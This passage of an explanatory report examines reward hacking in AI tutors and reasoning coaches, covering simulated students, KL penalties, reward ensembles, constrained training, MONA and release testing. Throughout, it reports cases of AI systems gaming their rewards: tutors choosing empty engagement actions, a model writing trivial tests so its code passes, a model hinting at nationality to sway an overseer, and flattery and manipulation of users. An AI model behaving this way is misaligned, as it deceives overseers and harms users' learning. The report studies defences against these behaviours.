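In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated students on the records of real learners in chess, English writing and mathematics. One learner's records are too few to train a model on their own, so they trained in two stages. For chess, they first trained a small model on 100,000 records from 100 players on the website Lichess, to capture what players have in common. They then trained a separate copy of it for each of 30 other players, using 1,000 of that player's records.

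Most records paired a position with the move the person played. The rest also included a coach's comment on a bad move and the better move the comment pointed to. The simulated players chose the same move as the real player 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 prompted to imitate the player. After a comment, they switched to the better move 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4.

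The first result is good evidence of realism, but the second is not. A language model wrote the chess comments, and a chess engine supplied the better moves, so the records don't show what the players would have done after reading the advice. A real player might follow it only half the time, but a simulated player that always followed it would get a perfect score on this measure. That simulated player would also make a tutor look as effective as possible.

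Yang and colleagues then trained a tutor, using the general chess model from the first stage as a simulated player. The tutor saw a real player's bad move and wrote some guidance, the simulated player chose a new move, and the reward depended on how much better the engine judged that move to be. For comparison, they trained a second tutor with GPT-5.4 as the simulated player and kept a third without this training. Eight competitive players rated the guidance without knowing which tutor had written it, giving 74 sets of ratings.

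| Tutor | Free of misleading errors | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Personalization (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 as the player | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The StudentSim tutor was clearly the most accurate, but the simulated player may not be the reason. The tutor's reward had two parts that the GPT-5.4 reward lacked, one for describing the board correctly and one for keeping to the intended teaching style. The tutor's biggest advantages were in accuracy and personalization, which these parts reward almost directly. Its lead in the quality of guidance was much smaller.

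The researchers reply that the extra parts use the simulated player's internal activity, which GPT-5.4 doesn't expose, so the benefit still comes from having trained a simulator. That is a fair argument for the system as a whole, but a team using GPT-5.4 could have added a separate program to check whether the tutor named the right squares, and the study doesn't show how much of the gap would remain then.

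The chess tutor is presented as a proof of concept that a trained simulated student can supply a useful reward, not as the best chess tutor. Chess suits the method unusually well because an engine can grade any move. A tutor for essays or everyday arguments would need another way to grade free-form answers. The raters judged the guidance itself, so it remains unknown whether using the tutor would improve anyone's chess.

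### What to check before trusting the reward

Developers should compare a simulated student with real ones on whatever the reward depends on. Adak and colleagues point out that a simulation good enough for ranking questions by difficulty may be useless for judging Socratic teaching.

The reasoning coach's reward might depend on how users revise their estimates. The developers would first check that simulated users start with realistic mistakes, such as ignoring past delays. They would then ask real and simulated users the same helpful, misdirected and empty questions. Suppose a question about past delays lowers real users' confidence by 10 points on average and simulated users' by 25. A coach trained on the simulated users will learn to stop after one question. If an irrelevant question also lowers simulated users' confidence by 25 points, the coach won't learn which question to ask.

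In the most demanding check, developers test whether the simulation can reproduce a result already known from people. For instance, they could run the two tutors from the Turkish school trial on simulated students and see whether the one that worked like ordinary ChatGPT again lowers exam scores while the one that gave hints does not. A simulated student that can still read the tutoring conversation during the exam would almost certainly fail this check.

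Developers should repeat these checks on the tuned coach, because its conversations may differ from the ones they first compared. Scarlatos and colleagues recommend a randomized comparison with real students before any wide release. For a reasoning coach, that comparison should end with a delayed test that students take without assistance.

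## Changing the objective and the training to limit gaming

Even a tutor that practises on realistic students can learn to exploit errors in its score. Developers can change the score or how far they optimise the tutor for it. The simplest remedies add one term to the reward, while the most ambitious require a model of how users would have changed without the assistant.

### Staying close to the starting model

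Developers usually begin by charging the model for changing its behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard objective:

reward − β × (KL divergence from the starting model)

Developers choose β, the strength of the penalty, to keep the model where its reward model is reliable.

The KL penalty for making a behaviour more common depends on how common it already was. If the starting model flatters users in 20% of its replies and tuning raises this to 65%, the KL divergence is about 0.5. If it started at one in 10,000 replies, the same 65% would require a divergence of about 5.3. The penalty is therefore strong against bizarre new behaviour but weak against flattery, which many assistants already show. *ARMOR* (2026) describes the same weakness in a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, which could settle on a few shortcuts with little penalty if the reference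 model already used them. With the penalty weight β at 0.1, training helped briefly and then became unstable. With β at 1, the penalty held back every change, useful or not.

The pull towards the starting model can also fade when the model has moved far from it. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) studies models that lose points for errors but may decline to answer. Suppose a model answers with probability σ(*v*), where σ is the logistic function, and *v* starts at *v*₀. The pull is then the slope of σ at *v* times the distance from *v* to *v*₀. A coach that at first gives an estimate 95% of the time has a *v*₀ of about 3. Once it gives one only half the time, the pull is 0.75. Once it gives one in only 1 of 400 conversations, the pull is 0.02, although the coach has moved much further from its starting point. If a coach learns to avoid errors by declining nearly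 every question, the pull will do little to bring it back.

In experiments on over-optimization, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping early. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, not on the penalty's strength. At any given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score, which widened the gap between them. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

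*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the penalty can't do more because the model still maximizes the wrong score, only within a smaller region. The paper also notes that some recent large-scale training of reasoning models succeeded without a KL penalty. One of its examples used rules to compute the reward, which is much easier for mathematics than for a conversation about a tram line.

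Developers can also update the reference model during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that periodically replacing it with the current model worked better than a fixed penalty or one that weakened on a schedule. For a reasoning coach, this is safe only if the new reference model has passed a delayed test, because otherwise each reset builds the latest drift into the baseline.

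Early stopping needs no penalty, but developers have to know when to stop. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method in which developers first train without a penalty and record the proxy score at which a gold model's rating peaks. They repeat this several times, then train the final model only up to the lowest of the recorded scores. The coach's developers could do the same with delayed tests in place of the gold model. If users' unaided reasoning was best when ratings averaged 4.2 out of 5, they would stop training when ratings reached 4.2. They would have to run several rounds of tests, and the peak might move when they changed anything else.

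### Combining several reward models

Another remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores, since a response that one model overrates may get lower scores from the others. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of each size for each of three tasks, using five pretraining runs and five fine-tuning runs from each. Models of the same size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of the same 16 responses, their choices differed more than half the time on two of the tasks.

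Combining several reward models improved the choice of summaries. When a single reward model picked the best of many candidates, its choice beat the starting model's summary 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. Averaging the scores of five reward models from the same pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and using five from different runs raised it to 90%. However, separate pretraining is expensive, and most teams start from someone else's pretrained model.

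The reward models in the ensembles still shared some errors. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. People had shown no preference for lists, which made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons used to train the reward models. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became short and vague when it was for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that when responses are far from the training data, reward models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so that their agreement looks like confidence.

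*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) had reached a more optimistic conclusion, but it used a gold model's preferences instead of people's. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains both the benefit and the limit of ensembles. If the reward models' errors average out to zero, the shortfall from the best achievable result shrinks with the square root of the number of models, so using four times as many halves it. If the models share a bias, adding more only brings training closer to what that bias favours.

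In the earlier choice among 100 versions of the coach, the winner's expected benefit was 1.77 with one score per version. Averaging five scores with independent errors raises it to 2.29. If half of each score's error variance is common to all five, averaging raises it only to 1.98, and adding more such scores could not raise it above 2.05.

Using language models as judges doesn't remove the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on the combined verdicts of several evaluators first became more accurate at school mathematics. With longer training, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, as also happened with a single evaluator. Five reward models trained on the same thumbs-up clicks will probably all reward flattery. The coach's developers would gain more from combining different sources of evidence, such as users' ratings, teachers' marks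 and checks of the coach's factual claims.

### Hard limits in place of a weighted sum

Developers with several scores have to combine them. If they use a weighted sum, a coach can make up for lost accuracy with enough extra approval. A hard limit prevents this because developers maximize approval only among versions that reach a required accuracy. The safety veto in the hospital tutor applied this idea to single messages, while most constrained training limits an average.

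The usual tool for enforcing a limit during training is a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable weight on the limited quantity. As *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) explains, developers alternate between improving the model for the current weight and adjusting the weight. They raise the weight when the model violates the limit and lower it, though never below zero, when the model meets the limit with a margin. Developers therefore have to choose an acceptable level of accuracy, but they don't have to decide how much approval a point of accuracy is worth.

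*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) tested such a method on choices between two candidate responses. The method maximized a safety score while requiring a helpfulness score of at least −0.6473. The starting policy fell short of that minimum by 0.2394, and the trained policy by 0.0006. Training also improved the safety score from −1.90 to −1.60. Both scores came from learned reward models, so the experiment shows only that training can enforce a limit on a proxy.

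Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that constraints only move the difficulty from designing a reward to designing the constraints. In the earlier example of challenge and flattery, the best version of the coach spent two of its ten units of effort on flattery and had a target value of 7. If the developers cap flattery at two units and measure it perfectly, tuning on ratings stops at that version. If their detector catches only half of the flattery, the coach can spend four units on it, and the target value falls to 4. The simulated booking experiment showed that detectors have such gaps.

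### MC-CPO, a tutor with prerequisites and cost limits

*MC-CPO* (Mastery-Conditioned Constrained Policy Optimization; Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) applies hard limits to a tutor trained with student engagement as its reward. The tutor repeatedly chooses which concept to present next and doesn't converse with the student.

The first restriction limits which concepts the tutor can present. A map of the subject lists each concept's prerequisites, and the system estimates the student's mastery of each concept on a scale from 0 to 1. The tutor can present a concept only when estimated mastery of every prerequisite has reached a threshold, such as 0.7. It chooses any other concept with probability zero, so training can't make it teach calculus to a student who hasn't learned algebra.

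The method also limits three failures: too little progress in mastery, too little mental effort, and engagement without any gain in mastery. Each limit has its own Lagrange multiplier. Olukola and Rahimi set each limit at a fraction of an unrestricted tutor's level.

The simplest MC-CPO example has two actions. The empty one earns 1.0 for engagement and teaches nothing, while the useful one earns 0.6 and raises mastery. An unrestricted tutor learns to choose the empty action almost every time. MC-CPO adds a cost of 1 for the empty action and allows a total cost of zero. The empty action is then worth 1 − λ, where the multiplier λ rises with each violation. Once λ passes 0.4, the useful action is worth more. After training with MC-CPO, the tutor chose the empty action 0.04% of the time and earned 0.6. A fixed penalty of 0.5 would have had the same effect here, but with the multiplier nobody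 has to guess the right penalty.

Olukola and Rahimi also compared MC-CPO with a filter that blocks the empty action after training. The filtered tutor earned almost nothing, because it had never learned to choose anything else. They prove that filtering can be strictly worse than training within the limits, but they assume the filter doesn't replace the blocked action. A filter that substituted the useful action would also have earned 0.6, and their condition on filters appears to allow one.

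A longer test, with five concepts in a chain and five steps per session, gave a less clear result. Teaching an available new concept succeeded 80% of the time. The empty action (doing nothing) has no prerequisites, so it was available at every step and only the cost limits discouraged it. The unrestricted tutor chose it 93% of the time and MC-CPO 30%, with large differences between training runs.

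In that test, MC-CPO earned more engagement than the filtered tutor (3.54 against 2.94), which Olukola and Rahimi count in its favour. But a tutor would gain almost exactly as much by choosing the empty action 30% of the time. The costs are better evidence for the method, because they imply that mastery rose in about 47% of steps with MC-CPO, 26% with the filter and 5% with the unrestricted tutor. A perfect tutor would have reached 80%.

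#### The severity index

To measure how badly a tutor games its reward, Olukola and Rahimi define a Reward Hacking Severity Index:

severity = (engagement ÷ unrestricted tutor's engagement) × √(average squared cost ratio)

A cost ratio is one of the three costs divided by the same cost for the unrestricted tutor. The severity index is near 1 if a tutor is as engaging and as costly as the unrestricted one, and near 0 if either engagement or all three costs are near 0. Multiplying the two parts makes sense because a tutor that bores students and teaches them nothing is bad but isn't gaming engagement. But it also means a tutor can halve its index by becoming half as engaging, without teaching any better.

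Olukola and Rahimi then trained tutors in simulations using concept maps from two platforms, Junyi Academy in Taiwan and a Chinese mathematics service (the XES3G5M dataset). They report a "raw" index, which doesn't divide the costs by those of the unrestricted tutor. The second row of the table is calculated from their average results using the definition above.

| Result of MC-CPO compared with the unrestricted tutor | Junyi Academy | XES3G5M |
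|---|---|---|
| Fall in the raw severity index, as reported | 18.4% | 39.8% |
| Fall in the index as defined above | 4% | 27% |
| Fall in engagement | 3% | 7% |
| Gain in estimated mastery per session | 18.3% | 54.0% |
| Training runs that met all three limits | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

On Junyi Academy, most of the 4% fall comes from lower engagement. The limits there were loose. Olukola and Rahimi set them at 90% of the unrestricted tutor's costs and then allowed a 10% tolerance, so a tutor had to cut each cost by only 1%. The cost for low mental effort didn't change, and the cost for slow progress rose slightly.

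The gains in mastery are more encouraging, but the experiments involved no students. For XES3G5M, the unrestricted tutor's engagement and all three costs match those from the paper's fully invented environment to every digit reported for both, even though that environment had a different number of concepts. The 54% gain may therefore reflect the simulator much more than the data from Chinese students.

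The comparison with ordinary penalties is doubtful for a similar reason. Subtracting the costs from the reward produced exactly the same results as leaving them out. Olukola and Rahimi say they checked that the penalty was active and found its long-run effect negligible. But on XES3G5M one of the costs was more than three-quarters as large as the reward, so a working penalty should have changed the results.

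#### Correct answers without a gain in mastery

Olukola and Rahimi also looked for gaming in the platforms' records. They counted interactions in which a student answered correctly but mastery did not rise, and found 90,485 of 340,988 on Junyi Academy (26.5%) and 6,269 of 199,605 on XES3G5M (3.1%). They take this to confirm that the gaming they model happens in deployed systems.

Ordinary practice produces the same pattern. If a platform raises a student's level after five correct answers, even a student who makes no mistakes will give four correct answers without a gain for every one that brings a gain. Reviewing familiar material adds more answers without a gain. The records also contain no evidence that either platform had tuned its choice of exercises to increase engagement, and without such tuning the pattern would not be gaming.

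The difference between the platforms may come mostly from how each analysis measured mastery. Junyi Academy records its own upgrades, while for XES3G5M, Olukola and Rahimi estimated mastery with a moving average of correct answers, which by construction rises after almost every correct answer. They attribute the difference to the students, who were right 65% of the time on Junyi Academy and 83% on XES3G5M, but the two measures could produce a large gap even with identical students.

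Because mastery is an estimate, a tutor can also learn to inflate it. Generous hints lead to more correct answers, which raise the estimate and unlock the next concept. Olukola and Rahimi found that adding random noise to the estimates after training barely affected their tutor, but hints differ from random noise because they push the estimate in one direction.

The reasoning coach could use prerequisites too. For example, it could wait to ask users to combine two kinds of evidence until they had shown they could find the record of similar projects. But a coach that writes freely has no short list of actions to restrict, and agreeing with the user, its least instructive action, has no prerequisites.

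### Limiting how often situations arise

A coach can also stay within every limit on single messages and still leave its users worse off after many conversations. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated treatment for diabetes. Their proxy counted the cost of insulin, so the trained program gave slightly less of it each time. Because every dose was close to what the original program would have given, a penalty on individual actions barely reflected the change, even though patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

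Researchers have proposed penalizing changes in how often each situation arises, a frequency they call the occupancy measure. For the coach, one situation might be a user asking for a number without giving any reasons. If this happened in 10% of exchanges with the original coach and 40% with the tuned one, the penalty would be large even if every message looked normal.

Their looser definition of a hackable proxy, which came up earlier, leads to a guarantee. Let *r* be the correlation between proxy and target under the original program, and measure each gain in standard deviations. Then

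target gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)]

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much the frequencies of situations and actions have changed. If *r* is 0.8 and the proxy gains one standard deviation with a χ² of 1.44, the target gains at least 0.35 standard deviations. If the same proxy gain requires a χ² of 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so improvement is not guaranteed.

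Chi-squared divergence penalizes rare behaviour much more than KL divergence does. Measured by KL divergence, the earlier coach that learned to say "leave this window open" had changed about a fiftieth as much as one that picks the better of two responses, but by chi-squared divergence it had changed nearly a third as much.

In the diabetes simulator, where scores closer to zero are better, the original program scored −72.6 and a program trained on the proxy without a penalty scored −599. A KL penalty on actions brought the score back to −73.4, and a chi-squared penalty on situations and actions brought it to −47.6, close to the −43.4 achieved by training on the true reward. The improvement was much smaller in a simulated pandemic, where the best penalty raised the score from −12.26 to −10.24, while training on the true reward reached −2.65. When a language model trains on single responses,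 penalizing situations is the same as penalizing actions, so the method's main advantage would appear only in training on whole conversations.

These results are for each penalty at its best strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues found by checking the true reward. To find that strength, the coach's developers would have to run a delayed test for every strength they tried. They would also need to know *r* for individual exchanges, but a delayed test gives only one result per user. The method also compares only what the log records, so a user who still types reasons but has stopped thinking about them would look unchanged.

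### Removing the incentive to change the user

An assistant that learns from users' reactions over time can get better reactions by changing the users. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. He would rate the first one he saw at −100, but it would convert him, and he would rate each later one at +100. A system that maximizes his total rating over three or more rounds does best by converting him.

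*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to remove this incentive. It calls part of the world "delicate" if its desirable state is hard to specify and deliberate interference could easily do harm, as with a person's political beliefs. During training, developers calculate the reward as if the system had not influenced the delicate part, so the system can respond to Bob's tastes but gets no reward for changing them.

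In a toy example, a person blocks the short route to an ice cream. An ordinary program pushes the person into a river and takes the short route for a reward of 10. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the program takes the long route for a reward of 1. It still takes the short route if the person falls in by accident, because treating the position as delicate removes only the incentive to cause the fall.

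The program may still change the delicate part as a side effect. The researchers tested this in a simulated recommendation service whose users became more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific training slowed the drift in users' tastes without making the recommendations noticeably less accurate, but it didn't stop the drift, and even random recommendations caused some. Developers also can't determine by experiment how much of a reward over several steps came through changes in the user, so they have to assume how the user would have developed otherwise.

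A simpler approach is to shorten the horizon over which training counts rewards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) rewards each step for its immediate result plus an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. Later outcomes don't affect that step's reward. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program would pass. With the short horizon, it received less measured reward but wrote programs that did better on proper tests.

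Training the coach with a short horizon would remove its incentive to hurry users through their first estimate so that the revised one looks better, because the reward for a careless opening would depend only on an overseer's judgment of that opening. But the method can't prevent gaming within a single reply, and its inventors give sycophancy as an example. They also think the method is probably unnecessary for current systems and recommend better monitoring first.

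Carroll and colleagues add that a short horizon can also create bad incentives. Clickbait raises engagement now but reduces trust later, so only a system that takes that later loss into account has an incentive to avoid it. An AI coach trained on one message at a time might hand out answers, because the user's loss of practice falls outside the period its training covers.

#### An assistant whose purpose is to change people

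All of these methods treat influence on the user as something to avoid, but a reasoning coach is meant to influence its users. If developers classified everything in the user's mind as delicate, the coach would receive no reward for teaching.

Carroll and colleagues recognize the problem and name educational assistants as a case where influence may be the main benefit. They compare eight objectives and find none satisfactory. Judging the assistant by the user's original wishes can lock those wishes in, while judging it by the user's final wishes rewards manipulation. One of their proposals is to allow influence only if every version of the user would consider the assistant at least as good as no assistant. An assistant might pass this test with a user who asked for practice and is glad of it afterwards. But the test also counts versions of her that she never becomes, such as one who has grown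 dependent on quick answers and resents being asked questions. If any version objects, the only assistant allowed may be one that does nothing.

The coach's developers could treat only a user's conclusions as delicate and still reward the coach for influencing her methods. The coach would then earn nothing for moving her estimate about the trams in either direction, but could earn something if she later looked up past delays for a claim it had never discussed. This removes the incentive to win arguments, but the coach still has an incentive to shape how she thinks, and her methods influence her conclusions. A user who learns always to start from past delays will be more pessimistic about public works, and may be slow to notice when a builder has improved.

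Training on outcomes also brings back the problem that short horizons were meant to solve. In another of the *MONA* experiments, a model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on them. When the overseer's approval depended on the decisions that followed, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries. Training a coach directly on delayed test results will similarly reward indirect ways of raising them. It would be safer to have teachers approve the coach's questions on their merits during training, and to use delayed tests to check the teachers' judgment. The developers would then decide how the coach should change people, and users could hold them accountable for that decision.

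### Which remedy limits which kind of gaming

The table matches each remedy with a kind of gaming that the reasoning coach, or a similar tutor, might learn. The remedies all limit gaming in behaviour except proper scoring rules, which limit it in stated confidence.

| Remedy | Gaming it limits | Gaming it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence penalty or early stopping | Strange replies that the starting model rarely gave | Flattery that the starting model often gave |
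| Ensemble of reward models | Replies that one reward model overrates by chance | Replies that all of them overrate |
| Hard limit on a cost | Giving up measured accuracy for higher ratings | Whatever the measurement misses |
| Prerequisites for actions | Popular exercises that a student isn't ready for | Empty actions, and hints that inflate estimated mastery |
| Penalty on how often situations arise | Small changes per message that add up over a conversation | Changes in users that the log doesn't record |
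| Path-specific objective | Making users more dependent because it pays | Changing users as a side effect |
| Short horizon with an overseer's approval | Hurrying the first estimate so that the second looks better | A single reply that flatters the user |
| Proper scoring rule | Misreporting confidence | Steering users towards easy claims |

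## Checking for divergence and deciding whether to release

Because no combination of these remedies rules out gaming, the coach's developers still have to check before each release whether higher scores reflect better reasoning by users.

### Measures that nobody tunes on

A held-out measure is one that developers record but don't tune on. For the reasoning coach, the most important is the delayed test without assistance, but its results may take a month, so the team also needs quicker measures. It could track how well calibrated users' opening estimates are and run flip tests, which Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) recommends for detecting bias and sycophancy in AI systems. In a flip test, a tester gives the coach the same claim twice, once as a user who believes it and once as a user who doubts it. If the coach puts the tram line's chances at 75% for the believer and 50% for the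 doubter, its estimates are based on the user's opinion rather than the evidence.

It is hard to keep a measure out of tuning, because choosing between versions is also tuning. If the team checks the flip tests every week and drops the versions that fail, it is right to drop them, but the surviving version may have passed partly by luck. At least one measure should therefore stay unseen until the team has picked its candidate. Someone outside the team should hold it, since people who have spent months raising a score will be tempted to look.

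### Comparing checkpoints

The developers should compare the held-out results with the tuned score at each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during tuning. In the invented example below, the team randomly assigned 400 new users to each of six checkpoints and another 400 to no coach. A month later, everyone took the same unassisted test. The table shows each group's average in standard deviations above the group with no coach.

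| Checkpoint | Tuned score | Delayed test | Left before the final question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 0.05 | 18% |
| 2 | 60 | 0.14 | 17% |
| 3 | 67 | 0.22 | 17% |
| 4 | 73 | 0.24 | 19% |
| 5 | 78 | 0.15 | 24% |
| 6 | 82 | 0.02 | 31% |

The tuned score rises at every checkpoint, while the test result peaks at checkpoint 4 and then falls. Their correlation is 0.98 over the first four checkpoints but 0.06 over all six. A team that checked its score against the test early and then stopped testing would have released checkpoint 6, whose users did about as well as people with no coach.

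With 400 users in each group, the difference between two checkpoints has a margin of error of about 0.14. The fall from 0.24 to 0.02 is therefore very unlikely to be chance, but the fall from checkpoint 4 to checkpoint 5 and the small rise from 3 to 4 could be. Checkpoint 3 is safer to release than checkpoint 4 because it is further from the decline and the difference between their users' results is small enough to be chance. Since the team used these results to choose the checkpoint, a new group of users should take the test before the release.

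The last column gives an earlier warning. The team would know within days that more users were leaving, weeks before the test results came in.

This design takes 2,800 users, so many teams will have to test fewer checkpoints and should choose carefully which ones to skip. A team that tested only checkpoints 1 and 5 would see a rise from 0.05 to 0.15 and conclude that tuning was still helping.

### Reading the highest-scoring conversations

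The delayed test can reveal that something has gone wrong, but the developers have to read conversations to find out what. They should start with the ones that scored highest. Suppose the coach has learned to mention a likely figure for the user to copy, and does so in 200 of 10,000 conversations. Scores in the other conversations follow a bell curve, and the trick adds two standard deviations to a conversation's score. A reader would expect to find the trick in two of 100 conversations picked at random, but in about 55 of the 100 with the highest scores.

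Good coaching also scores highly, so whoever reviews the top-scoring conversations needs those from an early checkpoint for comparison. A trick that turns terrible conversations into average ones won't appear among the top-scoring conversations. To find such tricks, the developers can replay the same opening messages through the old and new versions with simulated users, then read the conversations whose scores rose most.

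### User groups and people who leave

An average can hide harm to some users. Suppose the coach raises delayed test results by 0.10 standard deviations overall. If the two-thirds of users who already make forecasts gained 0.20, the remaining third must have lost 0.10. These users are new to forecasting and are probably the people the coach was meant for.

The developers should name the groups they care about before they see the results. If they test 20 groups and the coach has no effect on any of them, about one will still show a statistically significant difference by chance. Estimates for small groups are also less precise. In a trial with 392 people per arm, about 131 in each arm would be beginners, and the estimate for them would have a margin of error of 0.24. Developers who are concerned about beginners need to recruit more of them.

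The developers also need to count everyone who started, including people who never took the test. Suppose they assign 500 people to the coach and 500 to a reading list. Of the coach's users, 350 take the delayed test and 210 of those pass (60%). Of the readers, 450 take it and 243 of those pass (54%). But if everyone who missed the test would have failed it, the pass rates are 42% for the coach and 48.6% for the reading list. The true difference is probably somewhere between these two results, and recruiting more people won't show which group did better if they drop out at the same rates. The developers could pay people to take the test, or follow up a random sample of those who missed it.

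### How many people a trial needs

The most reliable check is a randomized trial of the new version, followed by a delayed test that users take without the coach. The number of users needed depends on the smallest effect the developers want to detect. A common choice is 0.2 standard deviations, which would move a median user to about the 58th percentile.

With *n* people in each arm, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/*n*) standard deviations. A result is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a real effect to pass that line in 80% of trials, it has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Solving for *n* gives

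*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (effect size)²

Detecting an effect of 0.2 takes about 392 people in each arm. Halving the effect quadruples the number, so an effect of 0.1 takes about 1,570. An effect of 0.15, the size found in the Taipei trial, takes about 700.

Several practical details change these figures. If a fifth of the participants will miss the delayed test, the team has to start with 490 per arm to end up with 392. If the team assigns whole school classes to each arm, it needs many more students because classmates resemble each other. With 25 students in a class and a tenth of the variation in scores lying between classes, each arm needs about 1,330 students, or 53 classes. Testing participants before the trial can reduce the number needed. If those scores have a correlation of 0.7 with the final ones, adjusting for them cuts the requirement from 392 per arm to about 200.

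A trial that finds no significant difference doesn't show that the new version is harmless. With 100 people in each arm, the margin of error is 0.28 standard deviations, so even if the measured difference is zero, the true effect could be a loss of a quarter of a standard deviation. The developers should decide beforehand how large a loss they would accept, and release only if the margin of error excludes any larger loss. To rule out a loss of 0.1 standard deviations with 80% power when the two versions are equally good, they need about 1,570 people per arm. That is a lot for a small company, which might reasonably accept a looser limit for a minor prompt change.

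The team can decide whether to release the update by comparing the new version with the current one. To find out whether the coach is worth having at all, the team has to compare it with a cheap alternative, such as a short reading. A trial with all three arms needs 1,176 people.

### What current benchmarks measure

Public benchmarks cost much less than a trial. Three of them cover behaviour that matters to a reasoning coach, but none measures a real user's reasoning.

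In *HUMANAGENCYBENCH*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on six ways of supporting human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to shape their future through their own actions. One of the six, Encourage Learning, uses 500 messages in which an invented user, usually a student, asks for guidance on a problem rather than the answer. An LLM judge marks each reply out of ten and takes off seven points if the reply gives a final answer. The average score was 30.5%. A typical reply explained the whole method and then stated the answer.

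These models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the test's design has limits that newer models won't remove. The users ask only for guidance, so a model can do well by following instructions, whereas a coach also has to cope with users who would much rather have the answer. The test covers only a single reply, and the judge doesn't agree well with human raters about what encourages learning. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.29 for this part of the benchmark, compared with 0.72 for whether a model left important decisions to the user.

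Longer conversations reveal other failures. In *SAFETUTORS*, Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models as tutors in mathematics, physics and chemistry for 11 kinds of harm to learning. For example, a student solving 3*x* + 5 = 20 asks whether *x* is 2. A safe tutor suggests substituting 2 to check, while an unsafe one gives the answer, 5, with a clear and correct derivation that leaves the student nothing to do.

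The largest change was in what the benchmark calls pedagogical relationship risk, which covers excessive trust in the tutor, dependence and emotional attachment. It rose from 17.7% of single replies to 77.8% of conversations. But in the conversations, a language model wrote the students' messages to push the tutor step by step towards a chosen failure. The increase therefore reflects that pressure as well as the length, and ordinary students may push less. Factual errors and similar problems fell from 60.5% to 11.9%, so a team that checked only accuracy would have thought the longer conversations were better.

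The benchmark also includes a score for whether students "can learn more", which ranged from about 6% to 13%. A language model assigned this score by reading conversations with simulated students, so it seems to provide little evidence about learning.

MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes the broadest of the three, with more than 800 metrics, each for one good or bad behaviour, and 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models. Of the 14 areas tested, models did worst on learning and skill development, where they showed the desired behaviour in 45.9% of tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in only 16.3%. In one conversation, a model began by asking for a student's own ideas and ended by supplying a thesis, an outline and a complete essay. In emotional conversations, models avoided inviting the user to keep talking in only 1.7%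 of tests.

The simulated users had hidden goals designed to provoke failures, so these rates don't apply to everyday use. Experts agreed with the judge in about 80% of assessments, but on some metrics the outside experts hardly agreed with each other. MIT Media Lab acknowledges that the main limitation is that its metrics are proxies. A model that passes a test of supporting agency hasn't been shown to make anyone more autonomous.

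The coach's developers could run all three benchmarks at each checkpoint with their own system prompt, because a model can behave differently inside a finished product. A sudden fall in scores would be a good reason to investigate, but a rise would show only that the coach now behaves more as the graders think a coach should.

### Why a public test becomes a new target

Developers can also tune on a benchmark, and they have good commercial reasons to. Leaked questions are the familiar problem, but *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which the developer knows what kinds of task the test contains but not the questions themselves.

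Suppose a coach could teach four skills: using past records, weighing new evidence, spotting missing information, and admitting ignorance. If a public test covers only the first two, a developer with limited training time will get the best score by neglecting the others. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published set of tasks that leaves some out can guarantee the best result for society, because a missing task might matter enough that the developer's best choice for the score is the wrong one for society.

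One proposed remedy is to draw the evaluation tasks at random from a set that the developer can't see. The developer then does best by training for whatever it thinks might come up. This can improve even skills the evaluator has no test for, as long as the developer believes one might exist.

Secrecy wears off as each round of results reveals more tasks. If the evaluator reveals *k* tasks in each of *t* rounds, and there are *N* possible tasks, the upper limit on the loss to society grows in proportion to

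*kt* ÷ (*kt* + *N*)

With 400 possible tasks and ten revealed per round, the limit reaches half its maximum after 40 rounds. With one task per round, that takes 400 rounds, but a score based on one task is very noisy. An evaluator can also keep correcting the test by looking for gaps, for instance by reading users' complaints, and adding tasks to fill them. In simulations built from models' answers to exam questions, the loss kept growing without these corrections, but peaked and then shrank with them. The worst combination was revealing many tasks and rarely updating the test, which Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks do by default.

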